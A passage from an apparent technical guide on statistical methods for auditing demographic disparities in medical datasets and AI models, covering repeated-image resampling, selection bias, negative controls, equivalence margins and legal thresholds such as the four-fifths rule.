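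The study measured how well each model ranked images and how often it made errors. It measured ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random image with the finding higher than a random image without it. The error rates depend on both the ranking and the threshold above which the model flags an image, and each model had one threshold for all patients.

For each measure, Lotfinia and colleagues subtracted the lowest group's value from the highest group's. This gap is almost always above zero, even if a model works equally well for everyone, because each group's value includes some random error. To find out how large a gap chance alone would produce, they resampled the patients 1,000 times. To remove any real difference between the groups, they subtracted each group's original value from its new one in each resample, then measured the gap that remained. The p-value was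 essentially the share of resamples with a gap at least as large as the observed one. They then corrected for the number of models tested.

Only two of the chest radiograph datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, record race. The table gives the racial differences within each hospital for the 117 chest radiograph models.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
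| Median difference in false positive rate | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Median difference expected by chance | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Median difference in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median difference expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest true positive rate in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two rates were unrelated. A lower false positive rate therefore did not necessarily mean that a model worked better for a group. Both rates can be lower for one group if its scores are generally lower and the model uses the same threshold for every group. The model then raises fewer false alarms in that group but also misses more disease. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore suggest examining the threshold before retraining a model.

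The results for AUROC are weaker evidence because the test could have missed moderate differences. In a separate check, the researchers added random noise to one group's scores to make its ranking worse. The test gave a p-value below 0.05 only 25% of the time when the resulting AUROC gap was about 0.042, and 64% of the time when the gap was about 0.078. The study does not show that the models rank images equally well for every racial group, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

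The result changed when the study tested the patients from both hospitals together, and the racial difference in AUROC was significant in 40 of the 117 models. All the Hispanic or Latino patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so a difference between the hospitals could look like a difference between racial groups. The combined test also had more patients and therefore more power, which may explain some of the 40 results. Adding more patients from the same two hospitals would not separate the effect of race from the effect of hospital, so an auditor should test each hospital on its own.

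### Shuffling race among patients

Lotfinia and colleagues also measured the effect of treating every image as independent. They shuffled the recorded races among the patients, giving all of a patient's images the same new race and keeping the number of patients in each group unchanged. Any remaining difference between the groups was due to chance. They shuffled 100 times and each time tested 13 findings with two encoders, which made 2,600 tests of each measure. A valid test should give a p-value below 0.05 in about 5% of them.

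| Measure | p < 0.05 when resampling patients | p < 0.05 when counting images |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 52.0% |
| True positive rate | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| AUROC | 6.2% | 13.3% |

Counting images produced a statistically significant racial difference in false positive rates about half the time, even though race was assigned at random. Resampling patients kept the rate of such false findings close to 5%, though slightly above it for the other two measures.

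The design effect depends on the statistic as well as on the images. In the comparisons of actual groups, the gap in false positive rate expected by chance was typically 2.10 times as large with patient resampling as with image counts. The ratio was 1.44 for the true positive rate and 1.18 for AUROC. The design effect multiplies the variance, so squaring these ratios gives rough design effects of 4.4, 2.1 and 1.4. The design effect for the false positive rate is higher than the average of about 3.3 images per patient in the test sets that identify patients, probably because the images were unevenly spread. One test set had about nine images per patient and another had fewer than two.

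Most of the study's findings about actual groups did not depend on this choice. Of 1,404 differences by race, sex, age or insurance, 911 were significant with patient resampling and 1,036 with image counts. The researchers also took 21 differences in error rates from earlier chest radiograph studies and adjusted them for repeated images, and 16 remained significant. Repeated images can easily create a false disparity, but they do not explain most of the published disparities.

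### Records that a filter removes

Researchers who use health records often keep only patients with "complete data", such as those with at least one diagnosis or several years of visits. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 such filters, one at a time, to four databases with almost 12 million patients in total. Two of the databases belong to hospital systems, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and Columbia University in New York. The others are All of Us, a US research programme that recruits many participants from under-represented groups, and UK Biobank, a British study of volunteers. The table shows the share of patients left after each of three filters.

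| Filter | Cedars-Sinai | Columbia | All of Us | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diagnosis | 41.3% | 72.4% | 88.7% | 93.0% |
| Observed for at least one year | 43.0% | 57.3% | 0.9% | 44.1% |
| Observed for at least six years | 18.2% | 44.3% | 0.7% | 43.2% |

At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. At Columbia, 18 filters affected American Indian and Alaska Native patients more than any other known racial group. In All of Us, most groups followed a similar pattern to one another, but the evidence is weak for the observation filters because they left so few participants. Patients of unknown race, who make up 36% of the Cedars-Sinai database and 60% of Columbia's, lost the most records at both hospitals.

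The number of significant filters does not show how large the racial differences were. The study used a binomial test to compare each group's share of the patients before and after filtering, and this test is as sensitive to sample size as the chi-square test. If a filter kept 40.0% of the roughly two million White patients at Cedars-Sinai and 39.7% of the roughly 373,000 Black patients, the test would give a p-value of about 0.008 before correction for multiple testing. Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend reporting each group's size before and after filtering, which lets readers judge the loss.

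A change in racial composition does not by itself bias a comparison of prevalence, since removing half of one group at random leaves its conditional prevalence about the same. The bias arises when the filter's effect on patients with the label, relative to its effect on those without it, differs between groups. Suppose a filter keeps a share s of a group's labelled patients and a share h of its other patients. Then

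odds after filtering = odds before filtering × s / h.

The odds ratio between two groups changes unless s / h is the same in both.

For example, suppose that 10% of the patients in each group have a disease and the filter keeps 80% of them, because sick patients visit often. It keeps 40% of the healthy patients in the first group but only 30% in the second, whose members have less access to routine care. The prevalence after filtering is 18.2% in the first group and 22.9% in the second. The filter created this difference of almost five percentage points, and a larger dataset would make the auditor more certain of it.

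Both assumptions in this example are plausible. Acitores Cortina and colleagues cite an earlier study of 10,000 patients in which those in poorer health had more laboratory tests and medication orders, and they note that minority patients usually have less access to care. But they did not measure how the filters changed prevalence or any other later result. An auditor can check this by calculating the disparity with and without each filter. This cannot recover information that the hospital never recorded, such as the insurance of the patients in the triage study who were not admitted. Weighting the remaining patients to represent the missing ones can help, but only if the recorded variables explain why the others are missing.

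### The big data paradox

A dataset also omits people who never became patients or never answered a survey. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the resulting error in an average. Let R be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else in the population, and let f be the share of the population in the dataset. The error equals the covariance between R and the variable of interest, divided by f. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

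error = r × √((1 − f) / f) × σ,

where σ is the variable's standard deviation in the population and r is its correlation with R. Meng calls r the data defect correlation. Random sampling keeps it extremely close to zero in a large population.

Meng's main example is a survey answered by 1% of eligible US voters, about 2.3 million people. Suppose that half of all voters support a candidate, so σ is 0.5, and that supporters are slightly less likely to respond, with an r of −0.005. This corresponds to response rates of about 0.95% among supporters and 1.05% among other voters. The size of the error is

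0.005 × √99 × 0.5 = 0.025,

so the survey underestimates the candidate's support by 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error for 2.3 million responses is only 0.06 points. A simple random sample of about 400 voters would be equally accurate on average, and its margin of error would honestly be about 5 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The value of r is realistic, as it is close to what he estimated for Donald Trump's supporters from a large survey in 2016.

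The pattern recurred in 2024, according to *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026). The poll's estimates of Trump's support were within the expected range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming. In some of the states with the largest samples, including California and Texas, they missed the result by more than ten standard errors. In India, two surveys in 2021 overestimated the share of adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccination. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that the survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was less accurate than the one with 2,700.

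*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that the data defect correlation covers only errors in who is included. Meng's formula does assume that the recorded values are correct, so it cannot account for errors in the labels. The reply also argues that a biased survey may still be suitable for tracking trends, which is reasonable if the bias stays roughly constant. Similarly, if selection biases two groups' prevalences by the same number of percentage points, the difference between them is still correct, although the ratio generally is not.

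In the formula, the selection error depends on which population a finding describes, so an auditor must say which one it is. If the finding describes only the records in the dataset, f is 1 and the selection error is zero. If it describes everyone in the hospital's city, f may be small, and the auditor cannot estimate r from the dataset because it contains no one with an R of 0. The auditor then needs an outside benchmark, such as an election result or a vaccination register.

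### Calibrating p-values with negative controls

Researchers who study drug safety in health databases also measure systematic error by repeating an analysis on negative controls, which are pairs of exposures and outcomes with no causal connection. For instance, *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* mentions a study of influenza vaccination that used hospital stays for injury as a control, because the vaccine could not plausibly prevent injuries. If vaccinated people have fewer injuries, something other than the vaccine must explain the difference.

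Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting observational studies*, used many negative controls at once to correct p-values. They reproduced three published analyses in databases covering millions of people. The first compared liver injury in patients who took the tuberculosis drug isoniazid and patients who took other drugs. The other two examined whether the antidepressant sertraline causes bleeding in the upper digestive tract, one by comparing patients who had bled with similar patients who had not, and the other by comparing periods on and off the drug within the same patients. The researchers then applied each design to the negative controls, which were drugs that no label, reference book or published study they checked linked to the outcome.

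| Design | Controls with p < 0.05 before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid, comparison of drug users | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 |
| Sertraline, comparison of patients | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 |
| Sertraline, comparison within patients | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 |

Only about 5% of the controls should have been significant. One cause of the excess is that some drugs treat conditions that lead to the outcome. Sucralfate, for example, treats ulcers, so people who take it are already more likely to bleed. But removing six such drugs from the comparison of patients reduced the average bias only slightly.

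To calibrate a p-value, Schuemie and colleagues assume that the biases follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with mean μ and standard deviation τ estimated from the controls. For a new estimate y with standard error s, the test statistic is

z = (y − μ) / √(s² + τ²).

An ordinary test assumes that the mean bias μ and its standard deviation τ are both zero. A larger sample reduces the standard error s but not τ. In the comparison of patients, sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2 (p < 0.001). The average bias for that design corresponded to an odds ratio of about 2.5, so the sertraline result was unremarkable, with a calibrated p-value of 0.71. The odds ratio of 4.0 for isoniazid remained significant after calibration (p = 0.01). In the isoniazid design τ was 0.54, so an odds ratio between about 0.33 and 2.7 would not be significant after calibration even in an infinitely large database.

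The researchers also collected effect estimates from the abstracts of 4,970 database studies, and 82% were significant by the usual test. If biases averaged zero with a τ of 0.25, only 38% would have remained significant. The other effects may still be real, because calibration also makes real effects harder to detect, and the true bias in each study is unknown.

In 2016 the statisticians Susan Gruber and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that the controls may not have the same biases as the drug under study. Calibration failed in their simulations, where the controls had a typical odds ratio of 3 and the drug had little bias. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues replied in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* that no reasonable researcher would continue with a design that produced such results for its controls, and that biases vary widely between real controls.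 When they calibrated each control using only the others, about 5% were significant, as intended. However, they acknowledged that they had no evidence that this accuracy extends beyond the controls, which is what Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen had questioned.

Their own example suggests a safer use of negative controls, which is to check the study design. In an unadjusted comparison of two painkillers, the negative controls showed so much bias that no estimate between 0.6 and 2.1 could have become significant after calibration, whatever the sample size. After the researchers matched patients on their likelihood of receiving each drug, little bias remained, and calibration hardly changed the p-values. This check is useful even to someone who doubts the calibrated p-values.

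In their guidance *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) warn that calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones if the controls do not represent the relevant biases. Negative controls can also be poor at detecting errors that make a real association look weaker, such as misclassification. The guidance cites a review in which only 4.3% of 184 papers that used negative controls explained why the controls should share the biases of the main analysis.

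To use this method, an auditor of racial disparities would need control labels whose true frequency among patients is the same in every racial group, so that any difference in the records must come from how the hospital selected, examined or recorded people. Few labels are likely to qualify, because recorded race is associated with so many influences on diagnosis.

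## Deciding how large a difference matters

After accounting for repeated records, filters and selection as far as the data allow, an auditor still has to decide whether the remaining disparity matters. A difference has practical significance if it is large enough that someone should act on it, for example by correcting a label, retraining a model or looking for a cause. No statistic from a contingency table can settle this, because the answer depends on the harm in each case, the number of people affected and what the model's output triggers, none of which are in the table.

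### From percentage points to people

A difference of 0.3 percentage points is three patients in every 1,000. Suppose a model screens 10 million patients, all from the affected group, and flags them for follow-up 0.3 points less often than similar patients from another group. It flags 30,000 fewer of them than it would at the other group's rate. If only 2 million of the 10 million belong to the affected group, the number falls to 6,000, although the difference is still 0.3 points.

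The harm to these people depends on what the flag is used for. If each flag leads to a scan, and one scan in 50 finds a treatable cancer, 30,000 missing flags leave about 600 cancers undetected. If a flag only moves an image up a queue that a radiologist clears every day, the 30,000 people may each wait a few hours longer. They could be better off if the other group's extra flags are mostly false alarms that lead to needless biopsies.

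An auditor can run the calculation in reverse to choose a margin, the largest difference that the auditor declares in advance to be too small to matter. Suppose that a hospital's clinicians and patient representatives would accept at most 4 additional undetected cancers per 100,000 patients in any group. If one flag in 50 leads to a cancer diagnosis, that equals 200 missing flags per 100,000 patients, so the margin is 0.2 percentage points. If only one flag in 1,000 did, the margin would be 4 percentage points. The figure of 4 cancers per 100,000 is a moral and clinical judgement that someone has to defend.

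### Tests with a margin

Hodges and Lehmann proposed in 1954 that researchers put the smallest important difference, called the margin here, into the null hypothesis. In a minimum-effect test, the null hypothesis is that the true difference is no larger than the margin, so rejecting it establishes a difference large enough to matter. An equivalence test uses the opposite null hypothesis, that the difference is at least as large as the margin, so rejecting it establishes that any difference is too small to matter.

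With d for the estimated difference, s for its standard error and δ for the margin, the auditor calculates

(d + δ) / s and (δ − d) / s

and declares the groups equivalent if both exceed 1.645, the 5% cutoff for a one-sided test. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645s, lies between −δ and δ. A 90% interval is enough because the true difference cannot lie beyond both ends of the margin at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5%.

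In CheXpert, women's images have the "No Finding" label 0.34 percentage points more often than men's, with a 90% interval of about 0.13 to 0.55. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.009). With a margin of 1 point, the two groups are also equivalent, because the whole interval lies between −1 and 1. Both results can hold because the labels differ by sex, but by less than 1 point. The groups would still be equivalent with a margin of 0.6 but not with a margin of 0.5, so the auditor has to choose the margin before seeing the interval.

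The two tests can give four combinations of verdicts, shown here with a margin of 1 point.

| Different from zero? | Equivalent? | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A difference exists but is below the margin | "No Finding" by sex in CheXpert |
| Yes | No | A difference exists and may exceed the margin | Fracture by race in MIMIC-CXR |
| No | Yes | No difference detected, and any difference is below the margin | "No Finding" by sex in CheXpert, with a design effect of 2.2 |
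| No | No | Too little evidence to decide | 10.0% against 10.5% in 10,000 records |

A design effect of 2.2 for repeated images widens the 90% interval for CheXpert to about 0.02 to 0.66. The difference is then no longer significant at the 0.05 level, but the interval is still well inside the equivalence margin. For fracture by race in MIMIC-CXR, a minimum-effect test resolves the uncertainty in the table. The difference is 1.24 points, and the lower limit of its 90% interval is 1.16, or about 1.10 with a design effect of 3.4. Both lower limits are above the margin.

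The same margin rarely suits every label. A margin of 1 percentage point is strict for "No Finding", which appears on more than a third of White patients' images in MIMIC-CXR, but very loose for fracture. In a large enough dataset, fracture prevalences of 0.5% and 1.4% would count as equivalent, although one is almost three times the other. An auditor can set a second margin for the ratio of the prevalences, because a small absolute difference can be a large relative one.

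### Who has to prove what

Tests with a margin also apply to a model's outputs. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) start from the null hypothesis that a model's performance differs between two groups by no more than a tolerance. They consider this suitable for external audits, where rejecting the null hypothesis means concluding that the model is unfair. A company auditing its own model might prefer to swap the hypotheses, so that it can conclude that the model is fair.

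If a dataset is too small to show whether a model is fair, the model passes when the auditor has to prove unfairness and fails when the developer has to prove fairness. Singh and colleagues suggest that an auditor might base the tolerance on the disparity in care before the model was introduced. This gives a concrete number and shows whether the model makes the disparity worse, but it also treats the existing disparity as acceptable, which patients in the disadvantaged group may reasonably reject.

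Their formula for the number of records is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² / a + σ₂² / (1 − a)) / (τ − δ)²,

for 80% power, where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the measure in the two groups, a is the first group's share of the sample and τ is the true difference. The denominator makes margins expensive. Suppose that a model flags 10% of one group and 12% of another, and that the groups are equally large. Detecting any difference takes about 7,700 records, but showing that the difference exceeds 1 point takes about 30,700. The closer the true difference is to the margin, the more data the auditor needs. The value 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test, whereas the hypotheses here are one-sided. With the one-sided value of 1.645, the auditor would need about a fifth fewer records.

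The number of records needed also depends on the measure being compared. In an example with a model that predicts income, Singh and colleagues found that comparing true positive rates needed about 1.6 times as many records as comparing how often the model flagged each group, mainly because only people who truly have the outcome count towards the true positive rate. For a disease that affects 2% of patients, only about one record in 50 counts towards that rate.

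Equivalence is hardest to establish for small groups. Suppose a label has a prevalence of 5%, and an auditor compares a group of 500 patients with a group so large that its sampling error is negligible. Even if the two observed prevalences are identical, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −1.6 to 1.6 points, so the test cannot establish equivalence within 1 point. The small group would need about 4,100 patients to have an 80% chance of establishing it when there is no true difference. With 500 patients, the ordinary test reaches 80% power only when the gap is about 3 points or more, so an auditor who reports "no significant difference" for such a group has learned very little about it.

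### The health agency's double criterion

Some organisations require a result to pass a size threshold as well as a significance test. In its reports on healthcare quality and disparities, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has long counted a difference from the reference group only if the p-value is below 0.05 and the relative difference is at least 10%. The difference can reach 10% with the measure framed as either a favourable or an adverse outcome, which avoids some of the problems that arise when an auditor recodes a label as its absence.

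The criterion screens out trivial results in very large samples. The sex difference for "No Finding" in CheXpert fails it because the relative difference is only 3.4%. But a fixed relative threshold corresponds to a much smaller absolute difference for rare outcomes than for common ones. With enough data, prevalences of 0.10% and 0.11% would just meet the criterion, although they differ by only 10 patients per 100,000, while prevalences of 50% and 54.9% would not meet it, despite a gap of 4,900 per 100,000.

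A double criterion is also weaker than a minimum-effect test with the same threshold. Suppose the estimated relative difference is 12%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 24%. This result passes both parts of AHRQ's rule, yet the true difference could be well below 10%, because the significance test only rules out zero and the size threshold applies only to the estimate.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known size threshold comes from US employment law. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, a hiring test or other selection procedure generally shows adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if an employer hires 50% of male applicants, hiring fewer than 40% of female applicants would generally indicate adverse impact. Smaller differences can also count if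 they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers.

Without that qualification, the rule would often flag chance differences between small groups. If an employer selects from two groups of 50 applicants and each applicant has a 50% chance of selection, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about a quarter of the time. The result also depends heavily on which outcome counts as selection. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a hair test for drugs. More than 98% of Black officers and more than 99% of white officers passed, so the pass rates satisfied the four-fifths rule, but Black officers failed several times as often as white officers.

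The federal appeals court in that case held that the officers did not have to show practical significance as well as statistical significance at the first stage of their claim, partly because practical significance is so hard to define. Another appeals court had ruled differently in *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), where Black candidates passed a written examination about 87% as often as white candidates. The difference was statistically significant, but the court found it too limited, noting that it would not have been significant if two more Black candidates had passed. That reasoning depends on how close the p-value is to the cutoff, which is affected by the number of candidates as well as the size of the gap. In a table of 400,000 records, changing two results would almost never change whether a difference is significant, even if the difference is trivial.

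The rule's official standing weakened during 2026. According to NT Lakis, an employment law firm, the Justice Department concluded in June that the guidelines' framework was inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. DLA Piper, another law firm, reported in a headline in *US federal* that the department had concluded the guidelines are unconstitutional. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective July 31. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November, effective January 2027. The proposed rescission has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

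National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and states could still bring disparate-impact claims if the rule were rescinded, because Title VII itself covers practices that disadvantage a group, whatever the employer intended. The rule has never been a legal standard for labels in a medical dataset, and it influences fairness audits mostly because researchers borrow its number.

### A p-value and V together

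A more recent double criterion comes from online experiments, in which a company randomly shows users different versions of a page. When two experiments overlap, the version a user sees in one should not affect whether the user enters the other. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes how LinkedIn checks this with chi-square tests. The system flags a problem only if the result is significant after a Bonferroni correction and Cramér's V is above 0.01, a tenth of Cohen's benchmark for a small effect.

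In one flagged case, 96% of the control group in a notification experiment never entered a second experiment, compared with 79% of the treated group. The chi-square statistic was 46,330 and V was 0.262. In a second case, V was 0.013, but the system raised no flag because the statistic was only 0.21 and the p-value 0.995. The V threshold alone would have flagged this noise. The figures in the second case imply a table of roughly 1,200 users at most, which is hard to reconcile with the several million in the analysis it illustrates.

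The check flagged about 4% of the documented analyses, and Hosseini takes the 96% pass rate as a sign that the check is well calibrated. But the audit covered only about 50 analyses, so the check flagged about two, and a pass rate doesn't measure how many faults it missed. The rule still suits its original purpose, because random assignment should produce no association at all and a flag only prompts an investigation.

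The rule is less suitable for rare diagnoses because their low prevalence limits how large V can be. With two groups of equal size, V cannot exceed 0.01 for a label with a prevalence below about 1 in 10,000, even if every case is in one group. If a minority makes up 10% of the records and a label's prevalence is below about 9 in 10,000, the rule cannot detect that the label is completely absent from that minority.

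The table below applies these rules to the five radiograph comparisons. For the four-fifths rule, it divides the lower prevalence by the higher, which uses the rule's arithmetic outside its legal setting.

| Comparison | AHRQ criterion | Ratio below 0.8 | p-value and V | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No Finding" by sex, CheXpert | Not met | No (0.97) | No flag | Within |
| Fracture by race, MIMIC-CXR | Met | Yes (0.37) | Flag | Beyond |
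| "No Finding" by race, MIMIC-CXR | Met | Yes (0.78) | Flag | Beyond |
| Fracture by race, CheXpert | Met | Yes (0.55) | Flag | Beyond |
| Fracture by sex, MIMIC-CXR | Met | Yes (0.78) | Flag | Within |

The rules give the same result for four of the five comparisons. The exception is fracture by sex in MIMIC-CXR, where the difference is only 0.42 percentage points but men have the label 1.29 times as often as women. The four-fifths results also depend on which shares the auditor compares. If the auditor used the shares of images without each label, all five ratios would be above 0.8.

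### The case against thresholds and the case for them

Critics of thresholds argue that they excuse real harm, and that the 30,000 patients in the screening example matter just as much if 0.3 points falls below the chosen margin. Small disparities can also accumulate. Suppose that patients pass through referral, imaging, diagnosis and treatment, and that one group gets through each stage at 90% of the other group's rate. An audit that applied the four-fifths rule to each stage separately would find no problem, but the group would receive treatment only 66% as often.

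Thresholds can also be arbitrary. No theory explains why employment law uses 80% or why AHRQ uses 10%, which is a serious objection to any universal number. Letting a developer under audit set its own margin is also a serious problem, because the developer has an interest in a generous one.

Supporters of thresholds reply that an audit based on significance alone also has a threshold, which depends on the sample size. For two equal groups with a prevalence of 10%, the smallest significant difference is about 0.12 percentage points with one million records and 1.2 with 10,000. The audit therefore tolerates larger differences when groups are smaller, although nobody has argued that patients in small groups deserve less protection. It also flags almost every label in a large dataset, and staff with hundreds of flags cannot tell which to investigate first.

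This reply is partly convincing, because a margin based on consequences can at least be challenged on its merits, but it does not answer the point about accumulation. An auditor who uses margins needs to measure the disparity in the final outcome as well as at each stage, and count the people affected even when a difference falls within the margin.

### Size-adaptive testing

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) argue for replacing fixed thresholds with significance tests, because a fixed threshold treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. The problem grows when auditors combine attributes such as race, age and sex, because the resulting groups can be very small.

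Their method tests whether a model makes favourable decisions about a group as often as about everyone else. If each of the four cells in the table contains at least 30 people, the method uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise it uses Bayesian inference, starting from a prior that gives equal weight to all possible sets of four cell shares. It updates this prior with the counts and draws many sets of shares from the updated distribution. Each draw gives a difference between the two rates, and the middle 95% of these differences form an interval. The method reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

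Ferrara and colleagues also calculated the group size below which no result could show a disparity. If a model rejects half of all people, it would have to reject at least 9 members of a group of 10 for the test to find a disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of all people, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. By the same reasoning, rare outputs in medicine require much larger groups. If a model flags 1% of patients, a group would need roughly 370 members for even a complete absence of flags to be significant.

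The researchers tried the method on two standard datasets, one of US criminal defendants and one of census respondents' incomes. They split each dataset at random 20 times, trained a model each time, and compared their test with a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points. For one small group of defendants, the estimated gap exceeded the threshold in every split, but the intervals were so wide that the test detected no violation. For another, the estimated gap exceeded the threshold in about half of the splits, and the test detected no violation in any of them. In the income data, one large group's gap was below the threshold but statistically significant.

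The two methods disagree, and these results can't show which one is right because nobody knows the true disparities in these datasets. In the small groups, a real gap of more than 10 points could easily have gone undetected. The researchers' calculation of minimum group sizes explains why "no violation" should often be reported as "not enough data".

The large group raises the opposite concern because the null hypothesis is a difference of exactly zero. In a dataset of a million records, the method would report the same trivial violations that make the ordinary chi-square test unhelpful. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) repeats the argument that rigid thresholds miss disparities in large groups, but whether missing a disparity of 0.12 points is a failure depends on the disparity's consequences. The method's intervals would be more useful if the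 auditor compared them with a margin instead of zero.

Ferrara and colleagues also describe the four-fifths rule as a threshold of 0.2 on the difference between two rates, but the rule concerns their ratio. If a model approves 10% of one group and 5% of another, the difference of 0.05 is far below 0.2, but the ratio of 0.5 fails the rule.

### Can a threshold move between populations?

Even a carefully chosen threshold may not work in a new place. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, studied decisions such as lending, where outcomes can cluster in certain neighbourhoods for legitimate reasons. Their measure compares pairs of people with similar qualifications and counts a pair when the person from the area with more members of a protected group receives the worse outcome. Pairs whose areas differ more get more weight. Pairs in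 which the other person receives the worse outcome add nothing, so even a fair system scores above zero by chance, by an amount that depends on who lives where.

To test the consequences, the researchers simulated cities of 800 residents, some with fair decisions and some with unfair ones. They set the threshold at the score that 5% of fair cities exceeded when outcomes did not cluster geographically. They then applied it to fair cities where outcomes did cluster, for reasons unrelated to the protected group. It wrongly flagged 21.0% of these cities when the audit used their true features, and 9.2% when it used estimates of them.

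The alternative was to calibrate each audit on its own city. The researchers fitted a model of fair decisions to the city, used it to generate 499 sets of outcomes, and checked whether the observed score was unusually high compared with the scores from those sets. False alarms fell from 21.0% to 6.2% with known features and from 9.2% to 3.4% with estimated ones. With estimated features, the more realistic case, the share of unfair cities that the audit detected also fell, from 27.4% to 22.4%.

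The researchers picked two of the simulated cities to illustrate that a borrowed threshold of 0.0441 can be too high or too low.

| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Average score if the city were fair | 0.0455 | 0.0363 |
| City's own 5% threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict with the borrowed threshold | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Verdict with the city's own threshold | Not flagged | Flagged |

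In versions with known features, the borrowed threshold still wrongly flagged 17.8% of fair cities with 1,600 residents, down from 25.0% with 400. Larger samples reduce the random variation within each city but hardly change the differences between cities, so the share of total variance due to those differences rose from 54% to 80%.

To calibrate on the local population, someone has to declare how much geographic variation a fair system may show. If they allow too little, the audit flags legitimate clustering as unfairness, and if they allow too much, real unfairness looks like legitimate variation. With known features, a moderately flexible model of fairness detected 46.6% of unfair cities, and a much more flexible one detected only 14.6%. Jafta and colleagues therefore want regulators to settle this choice before anyone examines the outcomes. Even then, Berkson's problem recurs, because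 larger samples can expose small flaws in the declared model. The false alarm rate of the moderately flexible model rose from 5.0% with 400 residents to 10.2% with 1,600.

The argument applies less directly to prevalence differences. If two groups have the same true prevalence, the expected difference between them is zero in any hospital, because positive and negative differences cancel on average. The argument applies more strongly to V, because the same cutoff for V corresponds to a different disparity when prevalence or group sizes change.

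The thresholds in the simulations also had a different purpose from a margin. They separated unusual scores from those that chance produces in a fair city, whereas a margin separates harm that people will tolerate from harm that they will not. A hospital can borrow another hospital's margin if a missing flag has the same consequences in both. A hospital that sends unflagged patients home needs a smaller margin than one where a radiologist checks every image.

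## Testing whether a model's inputs depend on race or sex

A model can flag one racial group or one sex more often than another only if its inputs differ between the groups. Auditors usually check for these differences one input at a time. For a categorical input such as smoking status, they cross-tabulate it with race or sex and run a chi-square test. For a continuous input such as heart rate, they first divide the values into bands or use another test. They then list the inputs with small p-values.

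In a large dataset, chi-square tests flag nearly every input as dependent on race or sex, including inputs that are almost useless for predicting either. Some auditors therefore ignore inputs with a small effect size, for example a Cramér's V below 0.1. But every input can fall below that threshold even when the inputs together predict a patient's race or sex fairly well.

### How small differences add up

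Suppose a model receives 100 laboratory measurements. Within each of two equally large groups, the measurements are independent and each follows a bell curve, but group A's average is 0.1 standard deviations higher than group B's on every measurement. If an auditor splits each measurement halfway between the two averages, 52% of group A and 48% of group B are above the split. V is then 0.04 for each measurement, so an auditor who flags only measurements with V above 0.1 would flag none of the 100.

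The AUROC (or AUC) can also compare the two groups. Here it is the probability that a random member of group A has a higher value than a random member of group B. An AUC of 0.5 means that ranking members by value separates the groups no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every value in group A is higher than every value in group B.

To find the AUC of a single measurement, take one random patient from each group and subtract one value from the other. If d is the gap between the group averages in standard deviations, the result has a mean of d and a variance of 2, because each patient's value contributes a variance of 1. The probability that it is above zero is

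AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve below a given value. For d = 0.1, the AUC is 0.53.

If we add up each patient's 100 measurements, the average totals of the two groups differ by 100 × 0.1 = 10. The standard deviation of the total is only √100 = 10, because independent variations partly cancel. The group averages are therefore one standard deviation apart, and the AUC is Φ(1 / √2) = 0.76. In general, k such inputs, each with a gap of d, separate the groups as well as one input with a gap of d√k.

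| Inputs | Gap in standard deviations | AUC | Patients assigned to the right group | Largest possible gap in flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 52% | 4 points |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 56% | 13 points |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 69% | 38 points |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.99 | 94% | 89 points |

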